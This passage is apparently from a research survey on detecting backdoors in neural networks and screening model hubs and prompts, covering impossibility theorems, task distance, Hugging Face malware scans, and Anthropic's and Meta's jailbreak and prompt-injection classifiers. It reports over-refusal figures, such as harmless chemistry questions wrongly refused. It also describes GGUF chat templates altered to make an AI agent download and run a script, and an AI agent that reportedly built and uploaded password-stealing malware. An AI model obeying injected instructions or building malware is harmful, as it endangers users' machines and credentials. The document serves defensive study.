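Two other results hold even if the backdoor is not cleverly hidden. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that must work whatever the attacker puts in the training data. The detector has access to the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean samples. If there are infinitely many possible samples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor.

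With a finite number $|\mathcal X|$ of possible samples, an error rate of at most $\alpha$ requires a training set whose size $N$ satisfies

$$N^2 + LN \;\ge\; L\,(\beta|\mathcal X|-1), \qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest overlap allowed between the clean and backdoored distributions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{7398}$ forms. With an overlap of 0.1 and an error rate of one in four, the formula requires more than $10^{3698}$ training pictures.

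This bound rules out a universal detector, but a detector can still work well on a known family of attacks. Most detectors make assumptions about the attack, for example that the trigger is small or that it works on every picture.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies how hard it is to decide exactly whether some pattern in a given patch makes a given ReLU network assign every allowed picture to a target class. The pattern's pixel values come from a finite list. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Certifying robustness involves only the "every case" part.

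The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The pixels in the patch set some of the formula's variables, and the rest of the picture sets the others. A trigger exists exactly when some setting of the patch variables makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. No procedure can determine whether a network has such a trigger with a reasonable number of calls to a robustness checker, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong.

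Wurm's result applies to the hardest networks and to triggers that never fail. Wurm notes that many individual networks may still be easy to check. A scanner can also look for a trigger that works on 99% of a sample of pictures, which is an easier problem.

### When detection is possible

A defender who can wait for a suspicious input has a better chance of detecting a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game. The attacker chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then replaces $f$ with $f^*$, which must give a different answer on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must decide which pair it has received.

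With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{VC})\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign labels in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible the functions are. If it is a million, reliable detection requires the attacker to have changed well under one input in a million.

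To win, the defender labels a small random sample of other inputs with the suspect function and uses these labeled inputs to predict the current input's label. A small sample is unlikely to include an altered point. The defender repeats the prediction with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's own label for the current input.

Christiano and colleagues show that when the defender must also be fast, detection is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, detection is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, though ordinary training may rarely produce the ones that make detection hard.

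The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so these results do not guarantee that a defender can catch them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a different advantage for defenders. Suppose the labels of poisoned examples are the model's only source of information about the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. The model must learn this rule to acquire the backdoor, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

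Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depend on a secret key, one learnable and one cryptographically hard. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together under the learnable rule, while both stayed at chance under the hard one.

This result is compatible with the existence of undetectable backdoors, because the attackers who build those control more than the labels. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, since the defender needs a representative set of labelled triggers, and anyone who has such a set already knows about the backdoor.

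Some defences work without detection. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them, and shows that for functions with no structure, a defender limited to queries can do no better than learning the task from scratch.

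### Task distance

The theorems above give little information about which ordinary backdoors are easiest to find. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure for this, which Reese and colleagues also include in the TrojAI report. The measure treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The task distance $d$ is the total variation distance between the task an honest model learns and the task a backdoored one learns.

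If triggered inputs are more common in the backdoor task than in ordinary data, then

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

- $\Pr(B)$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would activate the backdoor.
- $\beta$ measures how heavily the attacker's training data represent triggered inputs.
- $\kappa$ is how many times more common those inputs are in ordinary data without the trigger than with it.
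- $\Delta$ measures how differently the two tasks label triggered inputs.
- $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is usually close to 1.

Suppose a BadNets backdoor works on one of ten equally common classes, so $\Pr(B)=0.1$, and let $\beta=0.1$. With Tang and colleagues' estimate of about 395 for this attack's $\kappa$, the distance lies between 0.0097 and 0.0099, whatever the value of $\Delta$. An attacker can reduce the distance by poisoning less data, but this makes the trigger less reliable. The attacker can instead choose a trigger that looks natural in ordinary data and also keep the model's outputs close to normal.

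Tang and colleagues measured this for several attacks on CIFAR-10 with $\beta=0.1$. The table gives the distance divided by $\beta\Pr(B)$, so values near 1 mean the attack hardly reduces the distance. They designed one of the attacks, TSA, to keep the distance small.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small visible change) | 99.97% | 0.98 |
| SIG (correct labels) | 98.10% | 0.99 |
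| IAB (different trigger for each picture) | 98.09% | 1.00 |
| WB (normal-looking hidden activations) | 83.38% | 0.67 |
| TSA | 99.85% | 0.37 |

Keeping the labels correct barely affects the distance. The values for WB and TSA are probably too low, since the inequality and the published estimates of $\kappa$ imply that they are at least about 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. In tests with six detectors, backdoors with a smaller distance were generally harder to detect.

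Real backdoors are less precise than the formula assumes. A trigger is robust if slightly altered versions also work. Robustness increases $\Pr(B)$ and gives a search more patterns to find, such as the single tokens that activated backdoors in some of the language models Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned. A backdoor can also have side effects, which are changes in the model's answers to inputs without any trigger. These increase $\beta$, and a defender may notice them without knowing anything about the trigger.

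The task distance describes how hard the two tasks are to tell apart from random samples. It does not limit how well a scanner can do, because a scanner can read the weights and search for rare inputs. A backdoor that affects one input in a million has a tiny task distance but may still leave an obvious mark in the weights.

### Why detectors can still score well

Several TrojAI detectors had an AUC close to 1.00, which is consistent with proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. Such a proof shows that an attacker with enough control can build a backdoor that defeats every efficient test. The AUC is an average over the backdoors that NIST planted, which mostly came from standard recipes with fixed triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data would usually leave detectable traces, citing the success of spectral signatures.

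The high scores do not refute the theorems either. Adding more ordinary backdoors to a test set would make the average more precise but would not show how the detector handles a backdoor built on a hard cryptographic problem. Evading today's scanners is much easier than meeting the cryptographic definition of undetectability. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, two established scanners did no better than chance against evasive backdoors, yet new detectors classified the same models perfectly.

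## Detectors in use on model repositories and prompts

Companies publish very little about how well detectors work in everyday use. Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, the leading public repository, or hub, for trained models, from security firms that scan it, and from Anthropic and Meta, which have described how they screen prompts. These detectors mostly look for different attacks from those studied in the research. Hubs check model files for malicious code, while prompt classifiers look for requests meant to override a model's instructions or safety training.

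### Program code inside model files

Some model files can contain program code as well as weights. The best-known example is pickle, the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular neural network library. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and an attacker can add instructions that run commands on the computer that loads it. Hugging Face's model hub lists the functions that each pickle file imports. Its *Pickle Scanning* advises people to load models from sources they trust.

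Malicious code of this kind and backdoors in the weights need separate checks. The code attacks the user's computer and may not affect the model's answers. A backdoor consists only of numbers, so an antivirus program has no malicious code to detect.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time someone changes a repository, and warns users about unsafe files. Cisco has announced that it will provide this scanning using an updated version of ClamAV. Security firms add their own scanners, such as Protect AI's Guardian, which catches exploits in pickle and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

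Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, about one repository in 27 had at least one issue.

Most of these models are probably harmless. JFrog (2025), another security firm, reviewed the models that the hub had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of the alarms false. Many came from a Python function that ordinary machine-learning libraries routinely use. The hub had also marked more than 28,000 models "suspicious", including widely used ones, and JFrog argues that this leads people to ignore the label.

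JFrog did this count itself and sells a competing scanner, but *PickleBall* (2025) makes the result plausible. It examined 1,426 repositories with pickled models and found that 219 of them (15%) contained functions that a restricted loader would reject. Most of these are presumably legitimate, so a scanner that flags every unusual function will raise many false alarms.

The scans also miss some models. In an earlier study, Protect AI found 3,354 models with functions that can run arbitrary code, and the hub had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Some of these models may be harmless, since a function that can run code doesn't necessarily do anything malicious. But JFrog describes one model that the hub marked safe even though loading it ran malicious code.

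Even a correct warning may not protect the user. DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the hub usually flags a suspicious model without removing it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning, a small tag next to the file, as weak protection.

### Malicious uploads

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the most extensive search for malicious uploads, from November 2026. The search scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

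Two of the five repositories contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The other three had altered chat templates. A chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the altered templates added a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

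This works like a backdoor with a trigger, but the planted behaviour is in the template rather than the weights, so weight analysis would find nothing. An antivirus program may not recognise a few lines of ordinary text as an attack.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). An identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a model from one hub also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

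JFrog found fake models on Hugging Face that steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built and uploaded them. The agent's first test ran on its own machine and exposed its operator's credentials. A second upload contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

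In October 2026, the firm Pluto Security reported fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*). CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* describes two malicious models that another firm, ReversingLabs, found after Hugging Face's scan had missed them.

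Outside researchers made the discovery in all these cases. Files that the hub's own scans block on the first day rarely make the news, so these cases are not evidence that the scans catch little.

### Backdoors in the weights

Microsoft also treats malicious code and poisoned weights as separate problems. It scans for malware in prominent models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It presents the backdoor scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which extracts the trigger from the language model itself, as groundwork for checking models at scale.

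Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models, and Microsoft has tested it only on language models.

The announcement names no hub or product that runs the backdoor scanner and gives no results from its use, so it is unclear whether anyone had used it at scale by late 2026. Microsoft describes the scanner's false positive rate as low, but the published results cover only 13 clean models.

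The reported incidents all relied on program code or chat templates, perhaps because writing these is easier than training a backdoor, so they do not show how common backdoored weights are. Some models on public hubs may also have backdoors in their weights that nobody has looked for.

### Anthropic's classifiers for harmful exchanges

A jailbreak is a request worded to defeat a model's safety training. A prompt injection is often hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Like adversarial examples, both attack an unaltered model through its input. However, the attacker can write any text, so a detector cannot rely on the input being close to a clean original.

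Anthropic's classifiers judge the content of an exchange more than the attacker's technique. To train them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers on both kinds of topic. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these texts to vary the training data, and added large sets of harmless queries.

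One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues set the two classifiers' thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

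The best-known results come from two versions of this system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a subject. None of their 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

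That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, far too much for normal use. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human testers, however, had attacked the prototype rather than this version.

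In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both resistance to human testers and refusals on the same system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system first checks every exchange with a linear probe, which uses hidden activations that the model already computes. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion weights, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

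Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If the training treated every token alike, the probe would learn to suspect harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score $z_t$ over the last 16 tokens and give each position $t$ a weight in the training loss:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

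Positions with high scores count most, which focuses training on the part of a harmful exchange that looks harmful. This weighting also penalises the probe for its worst false alarm in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because a single high score is enough to stop an answer.

If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

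$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. During a month of real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. This was a shadow deployment, which usually means the system scores traffic without acting on it.

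The table compares the final system with three earlier designs. The exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together, and the two-stage system runs a classifier that uses less compute before it. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Compute is shown relative to the previous system, which is set at 100.

| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
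|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and fits the roughly 1% extra computing reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the previous system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The test questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between rounds.

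Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% that the table lists for the previous system, the drop is about a third. The two older rates come from different classifiers and different samples of traffic.

Some users, such as chemistry students, may also be refused far more often than the average refusal rate suggests. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

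Determined testers found universal jailbreaks for earlier versions of these defences, but none had found one for the final version when Anthropic published its results. Government institutes in the UK and the US also tested versions of the system, but Anthropic produced all the figures above.

### Meta's prompt classifiers

According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's classifier labels a text malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. This narrow definition may help explain why injection classifiers flagged almost none of the backdoor triggers in the tests by Braun and colleagues, since a trigger word such as "cool" doesn't override any instructions.

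The training data combine ordinary web text and prompts with public collections of jailbreaks and injections, artificial injections that Meta wrote, and attacks on earlier versions. The classifier has 86 million weights, and a smaller version has 22 million. On a private test set built from different data, Meta obtained these results for English text:

| Classifier | AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Time per 512 tokens |
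|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million weights | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million weights | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, had an AUC of 0.987 but missed almost four in five attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so its AUC was a poor guide to its practical value. Meta attributes the later version's improvement to a training penalty that discourages the classifier from fitting its harmless examples too closely. The first version may still be in wide use. Its download counter stood at 4.49 million in September 2026, although automated systems can download the same model many times.

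Meta's example code picks the higher-scoring label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The table instead uses thresholds that give a 1% false positive rate on Meta's test set, so a developer who copies the example may get different rates.

Long documents are also more likely to cause false alarms, because the classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time. A document of 5,120 tokens needs ten checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of harmless documents of that length would be flagged.

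Results from outside Meta vary much more. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* reports a detection rate of 97% on one set of attacks and a false positive rate of 3.2% on a set of harmless prompts. On a third set, the F1 score was 0.24, which means that precision, recall or both were at most 24%. This may be partly because other researchers count more kinds of text as injections than Meta does.

Groq lists the classifier *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* at $0.04 per million tokens, so checking a million prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $20.

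Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, state that Meta uses this classifier in production as part of a larger system for protecting AI agents. The system also includes a checker that reads an agent's reasoning for signs that an injection has changed the agent's goal. The published results come from benchmarks. DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the full system cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7% in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents. The reasoning checker caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

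A 2.5% false-positive rate could be a problem for an agent that works in many steps. If the checker ran at each of 20 steps and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

An operator can count the inputs a deployed detector flags, but can't measure its detection rate without knowing which unflagged inputs were attacks. All the detection rates given here for prompt classifiers therefore come from tests.

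Missed attacks on a model hub are easier to discover than missed jailbreaks because the files stay public and anyone can rescan them with a better tool. A successful jailbreak usually leaves a record only in the provider's private logs. The attacker has little reason to report it, so bounty programmes pay people to reveal what they find.

Such programmes can also reveal faults outside the classifier. In Anthropic's first programme, one apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

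Because attacks are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can also be false even when its false positive rate is low. If a scanner had checked the 226,310 GGUF repositories with a false positive rate of 0.1% and caught all five malicious ones, it would also have flagged about 226 harmless ones, and only about 2% of its alarms would have been correct. Someone could check 231 repositories by hand, but a false positive rate of 2% would raise the number of flagged repositories to about 4,500.

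The same problem affects prompts, but Anthropic does not report how many of the flagged exchanges were real attacks. If most were harmless, a provider might still accept the mistakes, since the system flags only about one exchange in 2,000, but a flag would be a weak basis for closing a user's account.
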